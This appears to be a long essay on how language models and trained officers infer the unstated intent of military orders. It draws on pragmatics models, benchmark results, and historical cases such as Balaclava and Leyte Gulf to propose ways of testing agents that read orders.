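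Now suppose the radio is failing and each extra word is harder to send. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) includes the option of giving longer messages a larger penalty. If the penalty cuts the longer message's weight from 1 to 1/4, a colonel who wants both the bridge and the ford gives the short message a weight of 1/2 and the longer one 1/4, and so sends the short one with probability 2/3. The captain compares 1/2 × 1 for "bridge alone" with 1/2 × 2/3 for both, and the probability of "bridge alone" drops to 0.6. If the colonel can't send the longer message at all, it drops to 0.5, and the captain can infer nothing from the order's silence about the ford.

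Greater rationality does not always strengthen the inference. Raising α to 2 increases the probability of "bridge alone" from 0.75 to 0.83 when there is no penalty for longer messages. When there is a penalty, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.56, because a more rational colonel also tries harder to save words.

The captain's expectations about the colonel matter even more. If this colonel wants nearby crossings held three times out of four, the same calculation, which assumes that using the radio is burdensome, gives only a 1/3 probability that the order means the bridge alone. The captain should then lean toward holding the ford, even though the order never mentions it.

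The answer also depends on which other messages the captain thinks the colonel could have sent. If we add a third, "Hold only the bridge", and assume that none of the three takes any effort to send, the probability of "bridge alone" is 0.5, because the colonel passed up a clear way of expressing either intention. The model makes such assumptions visible, but someone still has to supply the list of possible intentions and messages, which real orders don't include.

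### What tests of language models have found

In an influential early test, *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) gave models 600 short exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan responds, "I have to work." To pass this item, most models had to give a higher probability to the text ending "which means no" than to the same text ending "which means yes", while GPT-4 had to answer yes or no. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

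Models trained only to predict text scored between 51% and 61% when the prompt contained no examples. GPT-4 scored about 82%, and 86.5% when the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The best model had matched the average person on this test by 2023. But GPT-4 did much better on replies such as "Some", whose implication hardly varies with context, than on replies such as "I've gotta get up early", which imply a refusal only when they answer something like an invitation.

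*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared how five models and people interpreted utterances that sought information or directions, or expressed a feeling. Only the larger models came close to the human interpretations. The study used prompts written for the experiment, and models have done worse on natural conversation.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) included recorded conversations among the 271 items in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. They recruited 90 people to provide a human baseline. These are the shares of implicatures that people and the best model on each kind of item recognised:

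| Kind of implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unstated causes in news articles | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Invented two-line exchanges | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Recorded conversations | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Two of the models also got every "some" item right when the researchers removed the sentence containing that word. They had apparently learned which conclusions are usually true, so their perfect score with the sentence included doesn't show that they inferred anything from the wording.

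The gap between people and models on recorded conversations, however, may be exaggerated. People rated how likely each conclusion was, and an item counted as recognised if its average rating was above the raters' typical level. Half the items they rated included a second remark that undercut the conclusion, which lowered that level. The models had to choose "true" over "false", which is a stricter test. Some items are also debatable. In one, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course," and the expected conclusion is that the family plays golf near home.

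Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether models noticed when a later remark withdrew an implication. If battalion headquarters tells the company at Arden, "The engineers were looking for help at the ford," it implies that the company should send someone. Adding "though they must be done by now" cancels that implication. In recorded conversations, the best model recognised both the implication and its withdrawal in 40% of cases, against 72% for people. Orders often arrive piecemeal, so this weakness could matter more to an agent in the field than the scores on single remarks.

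### Whether reasoning models closed the gap

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with some implicatures and hinders others. Kou and colleagues varied only how much each model reasoned. With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. GPT-5 at high effort inferred "not all" from "some" 20.6 percentage points less often than at minimal effort, and "not both" from "or" 18.8 points less often.

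The change happens during the reasoning. Kou and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at various points in its reasoning and asked for an answer. It chose the everyday reading, "not all", 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 1.1% after it finished reasoning. The model seems to reach the everyday reading early, then reject it after checking what the sentence strictly entails.

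More reasoning tended to help when the meaning depended on context. Qwen3-8B became 17.5 points more accurate on one set of indirect answers, and none of the 14 models tested on that set became significantly worse. Reasoning also did not always make models more literal. DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally when it reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too in a yes-or-no format, but read it slightly more literally when given three options. Cho also found that, in small, older models, two ways of measuring the same inference agreed only weakly. A single test score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will read an order in another format.

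Reasoning models have matched people on some kinds of implicature, but natural conversation and withdrawn implications remain hard for them. Neither Kou et al. nor Spinoso-Di Piano et al. tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

A literal reading is not always an error. A literal agent would conclude from the engineer's report only that the engineer had removed at least some of the demolition charges. This would be harmless if the agent then asked about the rest, but it might instead take the report as good news and let the convoy cross.

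### From understanding a remark to carrying out an order

In most of these tests, a model picks one meaning from a short list, but an order may imply several things, and the agent has to act on all of them. Ruis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request to borrow a stapler. The reply "Here's the key to my office" implies that the person may use the stapler, that it is in the office and that the office is locked. A yes-or-no test would check only whether the model inferred the permission.

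Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) measured actions directly in *Lost in the Request*. They reworded requests to email assistants and other tool-using agents while keeping the task and the correct result the same. When the wording was indirect, GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate fell 22.4 points from 52.7% on ToolTalk, a test built on conversations, and 10.7 points from 90.7% on WorkBench, a simulated office. The agents mainly left out required actions. On ToolTalk, the rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. An agent at Arden with the same weakness would be more likely to leave the barricade up than to attack the wrong village.

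Shortening the requests lowered scores by 9 points on ToolTalk but did not measurably lower them on WorkBench. Formal wording lowered scores by more than 12 points on both. These results raise a concern about military orders, which are both short and formal. The penalty for formality may not carry over to well-written orders, though, because the formal rewrites often moved the main verb into a subordinate clause, while an order such as "Hold the bridge" begins with it.

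Removing detail from an instruction can also hurt performance. In *SynthDCB* (2026), a test of how well models control devices, Astra's success rate was 36.3 points lower with implicit instructions than with standard template wording. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because the implicit instructions omitted details that the scoring still required. Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *VagueBench* by having people confirm that each shortened instruction still had one clear meaning. For example, "Heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread". Across 1,303 pairs of instructions, agents in simulated homes succeeded about 20% less often in relative terms with the shorter wording, and produced an empty plan about 54% more often. These agents used older models such as GPT-4o, so newer agents may lose less.

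*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) covers requirements that a user never mentions but an agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios. These scenarios are closer to the problem at Arden, where a careful agent would look for other crossings before deciding what the order left out.

None of these experiments used military orders, and none varied how hard it was for the speaker to say more. Models learn largely from written text, and its writers usually had time to add another clause. Models may therefore read too much into what a hurried commander leaves out. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the order "Hold the bridge" in two versions, one written the night before and one shouted over a failing radio. If neither version mentions a nearby ford, the agent should be less sure in the second case that the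 colonel wanted the ford left alone.

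## Four misread orders as tests for a machine reader

The ford at Arden is invented, so its author can decide what the colonel meant. Real orders that went wrong make harder tests, because the people involved left records of what they wrote, saw and assumed. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg as cases where people misinterpreted vague orders, with disastrous results. That description fits the Light Brigade better than Gettysburg. In both cases, and in two naval cases from the world wars, the receiver lacked something the sender took for granted.

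### Balaclava, 1854: which guns?

On the morning of 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Russian troops overran several small forts held by Britain's Turkish allies on a line of low hills called the Causeway Heights, and captured nine British guns. Lord Raglan, the British commander, was watching from a ridge. At 10.40, according to the historian Saul David's *The Charge of the Light Brigade*, one of Raglan's staff shouted that the Russians were going to take the guns away. Raglan sent a written order to Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry on the plain below. The cavalry was to "advance rapidly to the front, follow the enemy", and try to stop the enemy "carrying away the guns". The order ended with the word "Immediate".

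Lucan gave his side to the House of Lords the following March, in a speech printed in Hansard's *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*. He could not see the enemy or any guns from where he stood, so he asked Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the order, where to attack and what to do. Nolan pointed to the far end of the valley and told him that his enemy and his guns were there. A Russian battery stood at that end, and more Russian guns covered the valley from both sides. Lucan thought the attack useless, but he sent the Light Brigade. About 110 of its 670 or so men died, and Nolan was among the first, so nobody could ask him what he had meant.

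Raglan insisted that he had wanted no such attack. In a letter that Hansard also printed, he noted that the order never used the word "attack", and said it repeated an earlier one telling the cavalry to take any opportunity to recover the heights. A reader who connected the two orders would have known which guns he meant. Lucan replied that nobody had told him they were connected. He also produced the original of the earlier order, which had a full stop between the promise of infantry support and the words "Advance on two fronts". Raglan's copy had no full stop there, so the infantry seemed to be the ones advancing. Lucan had waited more than half an hour for that infantry.

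The final order did contain clues. In the House of Commons, a member named Berkeley, whose speech is in Hansard's *Case of the Earl of Lucan*, argued that "follow" could only mean going after a broken force in retreat. The Russians at the end of the valley were not retreating, and nobody carries away a battery that is ready to fire. The wording therefore pointed to the captured guns, even though Lucan could not see them. His failure was a form of literalism, since he carried out what he took to be a plain command although he could see no use in it. (Lucan said later that the captured guns never moved that day, in which case Raglan's order also rested on a false belief.)

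The question "Do you mean our lost guns on the heights or the Russian battery in the valley?" would have settled the matter. Lucan's question was less specific, and the messenger he asked may not have known the answer. Lucan said the order to advance immediately left him no time to check with Raglan.

Raglan told Lucan that evening that a lieutenant-general should have used his discretion. Lucan answered in the Lords that army regulations required him to obey an aide-de-camp's message as if the general had delivered it in person. History Today's *Why the Light Brigade Charged* sides with Raglan. It says that the army expected senior officers to use wide discretion, and that General George Cathcart refused an order to join the attack without suffering for it. It argues that Lucan and Lord Cardigan, who led the Light Brigade, gave way to soldiers desperate to fight after weeks of cholera and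 taunts, and it claims that neither man ever pleaded fear of a reprimand. But Lucan asked the Lords whether a general who disobeyed such an order would not risk his commission, and he reported that Cathcart had said he had no authority to help. Historians still dispute how free Lucan was to refuse, so anyone who turns the case into a test has to tell the model how much discretion it has.

### Gettysburg, 1863: how practicable?

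On 1 July 1863, Confederate troops drove a Union force through Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and onto Cemetery Hill. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander, wanted Richard Ewell, one of his corps commanders, to follow up the success. Lee's later report, reproduced in Valley of the Shadow's *Records Related to Franklin County Regiments*, says he told Ewell to take the hill "if he found it practicable, but to avoid a general engagement" until the rest of the army arrived. Ewell did not attack. Union troops dug in on the hill, and Lee lost the battle over the next two days.

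Nobody knows what words Ewell heard. In HistoryNet's *Second-Guessing Dick Ewell* (2010), Kristopher White and Chris Mackowski point out that no written order seems to survive and that "if practicable" first appeared in Lee's report of January 1864. Ewell, in *Official Report of Lieut. General Richard Ewell* (1863), remembered an order to attack if he could do so "to advantage". Captain James Power Smith, who carried one of Lee's messages, remembered it the same way. Major Walter Taylor, who carried another, recalled a more urgent message: Lee could see the enemy fleeing in confusion, Ewell had only to press them to win the heights, and Lee wished him to do so if possible. Taylor's version gives a reason to attack and no warning about a general engagement, so it would push most readers toward attacking.

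Ewell saw a strong Union line forming on the hill and could not bring his artillery to bear on it. His men had been marching and fighting for twelve hours, and one of his three divisions had not yet arrived. A report also came in of Union troops approaching his left flank, so General Jubal Early, one of his division commanders, put two brigades there to watch for them.

Ewell was willing to attack if the neighbouring corps helped, and he sent Smith to ask Lee for support, but Lee had none to give. According to White and Mackowski, Lee also repeated the warning against a general engagement. But *Revisiting Lieutenant General Richard S. Ewell's Decision not to Attack Cemetery Hill* (Bednarski, 2014) quotes Smith's own account, in which Lee only regretted the lack of support, repeated his wish for the hill "if it were possible" and promised to ride over soon. Lee's reply answered Ewell's question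 about troops, but Ewell still didn't know which half of the order mattered more. He needed to ask, "If taking the hill starts a general engagement, do you still want it?"

According to Bednarski, Ewell was blamed for some 130 years, defended in the 1990s and has been criticised again since. White and Mackowski trace much of the blame to a campaign that Early led after Lee was dead and could not contradict him. Another HistoryNet article says that Ewell "flinched", and reports Lee's remark the next morning that the army had not pursued its advantage. Bednarski tried to settle the question with a list of principles drawn from Sun Tzu, the nineteenth-century theorist Antoine Jomini and a US Army manual, and found that Ewell had followed 88% of them. The figure is less exact than it looks, because Bednarski both chose the principles and judged whether Ewell had followed them.

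If the critics are right, Ewell read the order too literally and let a caution defeat its purpose. If his defenders are right, he correctly judged that the condition for attacking had not been met. A fair test therefore can't treat "attack" as the correct answer, but it can check whether a model notices that the two halves of the order conflict.

### The Goeben, 1914: superior to whom?

At the end of July 1914, the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, told Admiral Berkeley Milne in the Mediterranean to protect French troopships from fast German ships, the *Goeben* in particular. In the same telegram, it warned him not to be drawn into battle with "superior forces" unless the French were fighting alongside him. Milne passed the warning on to Rear-Admiral Ernest Troubridge, who had four armoured cruisers. The *Goeben*, a battlecruiser, was faster than Troubridge's ships and had 11-inch guns,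 while their largest were 9.2-inch.

Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, had drafted the telegram and later explained that by "superior forces" he had meant the Austrian battle fleet. The telegram also told Milne that his squadrons were fast enough to choose their moment to fight. That was true against Austrian battleships, but Troubridge's cruisers could not outrun the *Goeben*. A careful reader of the full telegram might therefore have worked out that Churchill had a slower enemy in mind.

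On the night of 6 August, the *Goeben* was steaming east from Sicily. A British light cruiser was following and reporting its course, so Troubridge knew roughly where it was. He moved to intercept it, hoping to fight in poor light, when the longer range of the German guns would matter less. He then realised he could not reach it before full daylight. His flag captain, Fawcet Wray, argued that the *Goeben* could destroy the squadron while staying out of range of its guns. At about 4 a.m. Troubridge gave up the chase and signalled his decision to Milne, who took about six hours to reply. The *Goeben* reached Constantinople, and its arrival helped bring the Ottoman Empire into the war on Germany's side.

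Churchill thought Troubridge had taken a warning about one enemy as a ban on fighting another, the *Goeben*, which was the ship the navy most wanted to stop. But a court martial acquitted Troubridge that November, finding that his orders justified him in treating the *Goeben* as a superior force in daylight on the open sea. Historians also blame Churchill for the wording and Milne for keeping his own battlecruisers west of Sicily, where they could not block the route east.

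The question to ask was whether "superior forces" included the *Goeben* on its own. Troubridge testified that he had raised this with Milne a few days earlier. Milne had told him the problem would not arise, because Troubridge would have battlecruisers with him. Milne later took away the battlecruisers on which his answer had depended, so Troubridge needed to ask again. An agent that stores a commander's answers in memory could make the same mistake if it doesn't also store the facts those answers depended on.

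### Leyte Gulf, 1944: formed or to be formed?

In October 1944, American troops were landing on the Philippine island of Leyte. Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet had the fast carriers and battleships, and Vice-Admiral Thomas Kinkaid's Seventh Fleet was protecting the landings. The two men answered to different superiors, and no commander in the Pacific had authority over both.

On the afternoon of 24 October, Halsey sent his subordinates a message listing four battleships and other ships that "will be formed as Task Force 34". He meant it as a plan in case a Japanese force came through San Bernardino Strait, north of the landings. About two hours later he told his own commanders by short-range voice radio that the task force would form only when he gave the order. Kinkaid's radio operators had picked up the first message, though it was not addressed to him, but they did not pick up the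 second.

"Will be formed" can describe a future event, but in a military order "will" is often a command to do something now. Kinkaid concluded that Task Force 34 existed. That evening Halsey reported that he was going north "with three groups" to attack the Japanese carriers. Kinkaid took this to mean three groups of carriers, with the battleships staying behind to guard the strait. This was a reasonable inference, because if the battleships were a separate force, Halsey would be expected to mention taking them along. Halsey had no reason to mention them because he had never separated them from the three groups. Admiral Chester Nimitz, Halsey's superior in Hawaii, also believed that Task Force 34 had formed.

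Kinkaid's reading was an invented assumption, and he relied on it for hours without checking with Halsey. Unlike Lucan and Ewell, he eventually asked the right person the right question, signalling Halsey at 4.12 the next morning to ask whether Task Force 34 was guarding the strait. The message did not reach Halsey until 6.48, and he answered at about 7.05 that the force was with him. By then a Japanese fleet had come through the unguarded strait and had been firing on Kinkaid's small escort carriers for several minutes. It sank one of the carriers, two destroyers and a destroyer escort before turning back.

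Many historians blame Halsey for leaving the strait open. His defenders point to his orders from Nimitz, which made destroying a major part of the Japanese fleet his primary task if the chance arose. Halsey blamed the divided command and argued that Kinkaid should have searched the strait more thoroughly. Those disputes are mostly about strategy, so a reading test can leave them out and cover only whether Kinkaid had enough evidence to believe that the battleships were in the strait.

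### Turning a case into a test

A tester first has to identify the moment of decision and give the model only what had reached the receiver by then. For Leyte, the file would contain the intercepted plan and Halsey's evening report, but not the voice message. For Balaclava, it would include the earlier order about the heights, which Lucan had received, but not the view from Raglan's ridge. Where witnesses disagree, the tester can use each version in turn. The three recollections of Lee's order, for example, describe the same situation in different words, so if a model attacks on Taylor's wording and holds back on Lee's, the wording has changed its decision.

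The tester should next disguise the case, because a language model's training data includes a great deal about the Light Brigade and the model could give the right answer from memory. The tester should change the period, the equipment and the layout of the ground as well as the names, since a cavalry charge down a valley toward a battery is recognisable under any name.

The Balaclava order could be adapted to test an agent that controls uncrewed vehicles. Enemy troops have overrun an allied post on a wooded ridge and captured three rocket launchers. The agent can't see the post through its cameras, but it can see an enemy launcher battery at the end of a road. The colonel, watching the ridge through a drone, orders: "Move up fast, follow the enemy and stop them taking the launchers away. Immediate." An hour earlier, the colonel had told the agent to retake the ridge if it got the chance.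 When the agent asks which launchers the colonel means, a staff officer replies, "The ones at the end of the road."

After each run, the tester can ask a fresh copy of the model whether the scenario resembles any historical event. A model that doesn't name Balaclava may still have used it, so each case also needs a twin in which the other reading is correct. In the twin, the colonel's earlier order was to destroy the enemy battery, and the new order tells the agent to stop the launchers "getting away down the road". A model that chooses the ridge both times is relying on memory or habit.

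The twin changes several things at once. To find out which facts a model uses, the tester has to change one fact and leave everything else alone. These changes would suit the four cases:

| Case | Fact to change | How a good reader should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Balaclava | The receiver can see the enemy removing the captured guns | Become much more confident that the order means those guns |
| Gettysburg | The rest of the army has arrived | Stop treating the warning about a general engagement as a reason to wait |
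| *Goeben* | The warning names the Austrian fleet | Stop treating it as a ban on fighting the *Goeben* |
| Leyte Gulf | The receiver also hears that the force will form only on Halsey's order | Stop assuming that anyone is guarding the strait |

Changing the colonel to a major, or the launchers from green to grey, should not change how a model reads the order. If it does, the model's original answer was partly luck. Models can also give different answers to identical inputs, so each version needs many runs.

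The tester then scores the reading, the action and the question separately. For the reading, the model lists what the order could mean and gives each meaning a probability. It should do this in a separate run from the action, because a request for alternatives may lead it to detect an ambiguity it would otherwise have missed.

Officers who don't know how the case turned out can decide beforehand which actions would be acceptable, and there may be several. At Balaclava, Lucan might have moved the cavalry forward slowly to where he could see the heights, which would have been useful under either reading of the order and left him free to change course.

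A useful question has to go to someone who knows the answer, distinguish between the likely readings, and come early enough for a reply. Lucan asked the wrong person, Ewell asked the right person about something else, and Kinkaid asked too late. To test whether an agent asks useful questions, the tester has to simulate a commander who replies after a realistic delay. Some replies should be as unhelpful as Nolan's, to see whether the agent notices that it still doesn't know which launchers the colonel means.

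A single combined score would hide these differences. One agent might misread the order but avoid harm by asking first, while another might read it correctly and charge anyway. Engineers would need to fix different things in each. Officers who don't recognise the case should work from the same file, to provide a human baseline.

### Hindsight and a biased sample

Readers today know that Raglan meant the guns on the heights, so Lucan's reading looks foolish. A test built on such cases may therefore reward models for agreeing with what people learned afterwards.

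The outcome of an action does not prove whether the order behind it was read correctly. *A Counterfactual Study of the Charge of the Light Brigade* (Connors, Armstrong and Bonnett, 2015) used a mathematical model to estimate what would have happened if the cavalry had charged the heights, if the Heavy Brigade had joined in, or both. All the alternatives led to heavier British casualties than the real charge. The estimates are rough because they come from a model adapted from research on naval combat, as The Conversation's *Could the Charge of the Light Brigade have worked* explains, and the researchers calibrated it against a single battle. The study also compared only different charges, while Raglan denied having ordered a charge at all. Even so, Lucan might have lost more men if he had read the order correctly.

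The same uncertainty affects the other cases. *Gettysburg Day One* concludes that a further Confederate attack that evening had almost no chance of success. Troubridge might have stopped the *Goeben* or lost his squadron. Four days before Troubridge's court martial began, Rear-Admiral Christopher Cradock took a weaker British force into battle off Coronel, Chile, and lost two cruisers with everyone aboard. Scorers should therefore judge a model's decision by the information it had, and they should not know how the battle ended.

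Hindsight can also affect the file that the model receives. Someone who knows why the order failed will tend to include the fact that mattered and leave out most of those that did not. A model given five messages, one of them about the captured launchers, can guess that the launchers are important. Kinkaid read Halsey's messages among a great many others, on a night when part of his own fleet was fighting in another strait, and the file should include that kind of traffic. The surviving records are also biased, because Lucan and Ewell described what they had seen after others had begun to blame them or had reason to. Messages written before the outcome are safer evidence, and where a detail is in doubt, the tester should run the test with each version of it.

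The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because historians remember orders that led to disaster and rarely study the ones that subordinates understood. The day before the fighting at Gettysburg, Lee told Ewell to march to Cashtown or Gettysburg, as circumstances might dictate. The next morning Ewell learned that another corps was advancing on Gettysburg, turned his leading division toward the town and told Lee what he was doing. This order left as much to Ewell's judgment as the later one about the hill, and it worked. Lucan had also used his initiative successfully a few hours before the disaster. He was moving heavy cavalry to support the Turks, as Raglan had ordered, when Russian cavalry appeared over a hill. He ordered an immediate charge, which drove them back.

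A test containing only disasters would favour agents that ask too many questions. Suppose 4 orders in 100 need a question and the other 96 are clear enough to carry out. An agent that queries every order would score perfectly on the four disasters, but in service it would send 96 unnecessary messages for every 4 useful ones. Testers therefore also need ordinary orders, including some where waiting for an answer would lose the opportunity. They also need cases where an officer did well by departing from the wording of an order, as Nelson did at Copenhagen in 1801, and cases where an officer kept to an order that no longer fit the situation, as Marshal Grouchy did during the Waterloo campaign in 1815.

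Even then, four famous cases can't show how often a model will misread orders. A hundred versions of Balaclava are still one case. A model may handle all of them well because it is good at working out which object a phrase refers to, yet still make Kinkaid's mistake about whether a plan had already been carried out. Historical cases are better for finding out what kind of mistake a model makes and which missing fact would have prevented it. To estimate how often a model makes such mistakes, researchers would need a large sample of routine orders.

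## How well officers and models work out what an order requires

Judging whether a model reads orders as well as a trained officer requires knowing how often trained officers read them correctly. Famous disasters can't show that rate. Lawrence Shattuck, who taught at the US Military Academy, tried to measure it in ordinary battalions in the 1990s, and the officers did much worse than one would expect from doctrine.

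### Sixteen company commanders and two surprises

*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a simulation with four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order and wrote his own order from it, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then wrote their orders and gave him a backbrief.

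An investigator read all these orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, the company could not carry out its mission as ordered but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The written intent was enough to guide a decision in both cases.

The battalion commander explained how he would expect his company commanders to respond to certain surprises. The company commanders faced the same surprises and reasoned aloud on video about what to do. He then watched the recordings and decided whether each response matched his intent.

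The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods excluded six of those. In three, the company commander had misunderstood the reports, so he stayed where he was, which happened to be what his superior wanted. In the other three, the battalion commander accepted a substantially different action because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34% of all responses.

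The standard behind the 34% may be too strict. A statement of intent is meant to allow several acceptable actions, and the battalion commander is the best authority on which ones his own intent allowed. Removing only the three lucky matches leaves 14 responses, or 44%. The sample is also very small. Even if the 32 responses were independent, 11 matches would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 52%, and they were not independent, since each company commander gave two responses and four of them shared a superior.

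Company commanders who matched the intent usually began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the written intent and procedures, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who did not match it generally never mentioned the intent statement. One planned a move he had no time to complete. A few would not act until they had more information. Others kept to their assigned mission even though a major event nearby had put the wider aim at risk.

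Shattuck and Woods compare these failures with errors that Woods and other researchers had found in nuclear power plants. Some operators kept following a procedure when it no longer fit the situation, which in an officer would be literalism. Others departed from the procedure without knowing enough to do so safely. An officer who does the same may overreach, although he can also adapt badly while staying within his authority.

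The company commanders had served under their superiors for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer showed no clear advantage. This is some evidence against the idea that a captain learns a colonel's unstated intent by working with him, though sixteen officers are too few to refute it.

The orders were partly to blame, because many of the intent statements described a method in detail. Shattuck and Woods liken this to a single path through a problem. When something unexpected blocks the path, a subordinate who knows only that path has no guidance on what to do instead. Shattuck and Woods want the intent to define the range of acceptable solutions, so that the subordinate can look for another one. An agent given one of these statements would have had the same difficulty as the captains.

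An agent could interpret orders "as a trained officer would" and still be wrong more often than right. In Shattuck's study, trained officers satisfied their commander for the right reasons less than half the time. He deliberately chose situations in which the plan no longer applied, so his figures don't mean that officers misread two orders in three. But those are the situations for which commanders write a statement of intent. A commander deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know how often it is wrong, as well as how it compares with trained officers.

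### Other evidence about human staffs

In *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007) asked members of a coalition headquarters and two brigades to judge 24 statements about the situation and the commander's wishes as true or false. The test took place during a peace-enforcement exercise in Singapore in October 2006. One true statement was that sharing information with aid organisations fitted the commander's aim of avoiding civilian casualties. A false one was that it would suit him for the coalition to receive media credit for recapturing a naval base.

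The researchers scored the answers using d′ (d-prime), which is zero for someone who can't tell true statements from false ones and rises with accuracy. One group, which had email, text chat and face-to-face meetings, averaged 1.35. Another group, which also had video conferencing and shared maps and documents, averaged 0.49. For people with no bias toward answering true or false, those scores correspond to about 75% and 60% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

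The extra tools may not have caused the difference. About two-thirds of the first group had served in similar operations, compared with 18% of those in the second group who answered that question. The first group's commander had also made one officer responsible for making sure everyone understood his intent. Thomas and his colleagues found no significant difference in how confident the two groups were. The officers who understood the commander less well apparently didn't realise it, and so had little reason to ask him questions.

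Older research also found weaknesses in how human staffs plan. *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993) reviewed two decades of studies of US Army staffs. More than 60% of the units in one Army training programme had produced unsatisfactory plans. Staffs sometimes shared as little as 17% of the significant information they had, and they often failed to verify assumptions. Better planners tried to find out how their plans could go wrong. These figures are more than thirty years old, but they are a reason not to assume that a human staff would score perfectly on a planning test.

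### How MA-Bench works

Staffs interpret orders largely during mission analysis, and engineers already want language models to do this for them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes using a model to extract specified tasks, objectives and implied tasks from an order. The specified tasks are written in the order, but the model has to infer the implied ones, such as securing a route so that other troops can seize an objective.

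*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis as a whole. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises involving real countries. They prepared a packet of ten to twelve documents for each crisis, like those a staff would receive, including orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The packets run from about 36,000 to 243,000 characters and include unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures.

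The model has to turn the packet into a brief of no more than 3,000 words that covers twelve things, including the specified, implied and essential tasks, the assumptions and the risks. It has to use only the documents and point out any gaps.

Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items to mark the briefs and sorted them by how a reader would reach the answer. Some answers are stated in one document, while others require the reader to combine several facts. The rest are planning judgements, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say appear in no document and have to be inferred.

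One scenario, Gulf Guardian, is set around Cuba. The US president has declared a no-fly zone over the coast to protect civilians, and planners also have orders to prepare for regime change in case the government later decides on it. A brief passes one item if it reports the no-fly zone and the president's warning against further killings, both of which the documents state. It passes a harder item if it states that protecting civilians and preparing for regime change conflict and must be kept apart, because a rescue that looked like preparation for an invasion would support the accusations of Cuba's allies.

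Most items are requirements, worth 9, 5 or 2 points according to importance. About 12% describe a specific wrong move, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and cost a brief 5 or 9 points if it makes that move. The score is:

S = (points for requirements met − points for wrong moves made) ÷ (points for all requirements)

Suppose experts wrote four scoring items for the order at Arden. A brief earns 9 points for stating that trucks must be able to cross the bridge, 5 for raising the question of a late convoy and 2 for mentioning the ford downstream. It loses 9 for presenting as fact a rumour that the far bank is clear. The three requirements total 16 points. A brief that misses only the ford and does not present the rumour as fact scores 14/16, or 0.875. One that meets all three requirements but presents the rumour as fact scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44. One that presents the rumour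 as fact and meets no requirement scores −9/16, or −0.56.

The researchers also report the simple percentage of items that were right. That figure counts each avoided mistake as a right item, so a blank answer would score about 12%.

### What the models found and left out

Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62% of items right and a weighted score of 0.574. Grok 4.6 got 58%, Claude Opus 5 got 56%, and the weakest model got 38%. With only ten scenarios, the differences between neighbouring models are too small to mean much. Four model families had both a stronger and a weaker member in the test, and the stronger one scored higher in three of them, so newer models may do better. Reasoning effort made little difference. Raising it from low to high changed a model's score by at most 0.08, and did not always raise it.

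Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58.1% of requirements when one document stated the answer, 49.0% when the model had to combine facts and 33.4% when it had to infer a judgement. Every model showed the same decline. The results also varied greatly between parts of the brief, as this selection shows:

| Part of the brief | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 71.9% |
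| Higher mission and intent | 66.2% |
| Restated mission | 54.9% |
| Known facts | 49.0% |
| Assumptions | 42.3% |
| Specified, implied and essential tasks | 41.5% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38.0% |
| Commander's critical information requirements | 30.7% |

Models scored 66.2% on higher mission and intent, but a brief can pass some of these items by repeating the higher commander's guidance from the packet, so the score doesn't show how often models worked out what a commander had left unsaid. The item about the no-fly zone belongs to this part. The 41.5% for tasks is closer to the problem at Arden, although it combines specified tasks, which the model could copy, with implied ones.

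Critical information requirements are what a commander needs to know before making particular decisions. A planner identifies them by imagining how the operation might develop and what the commander would then have to decide. In one Gulf Guardian brief, Claude Opus 5 included the question of whether an aircraft carrier group would be available. It failed the item because it left out whether the plans for going ashore and for regime change were ready, and did not connect the question to the recommendation the commander would have to make to the government.

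The same brief shows how a model can have every fact it needs and still miss the commander's reasoning. The brief listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one section and recommended publishing evidence of the killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's hold on the country, which was the basis of the commander's whole approach. An agent that missed this connection might protect civilians as instructed but have no basis for choosing between two ways of doing so.

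Simpler omissions were common too. The packet listed seven governments that had offered help or agreed to take in refugees. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 cited the relevant paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". In another brief on the same packet, it named all seven, so it could find the names and fit them into 3,000 words.

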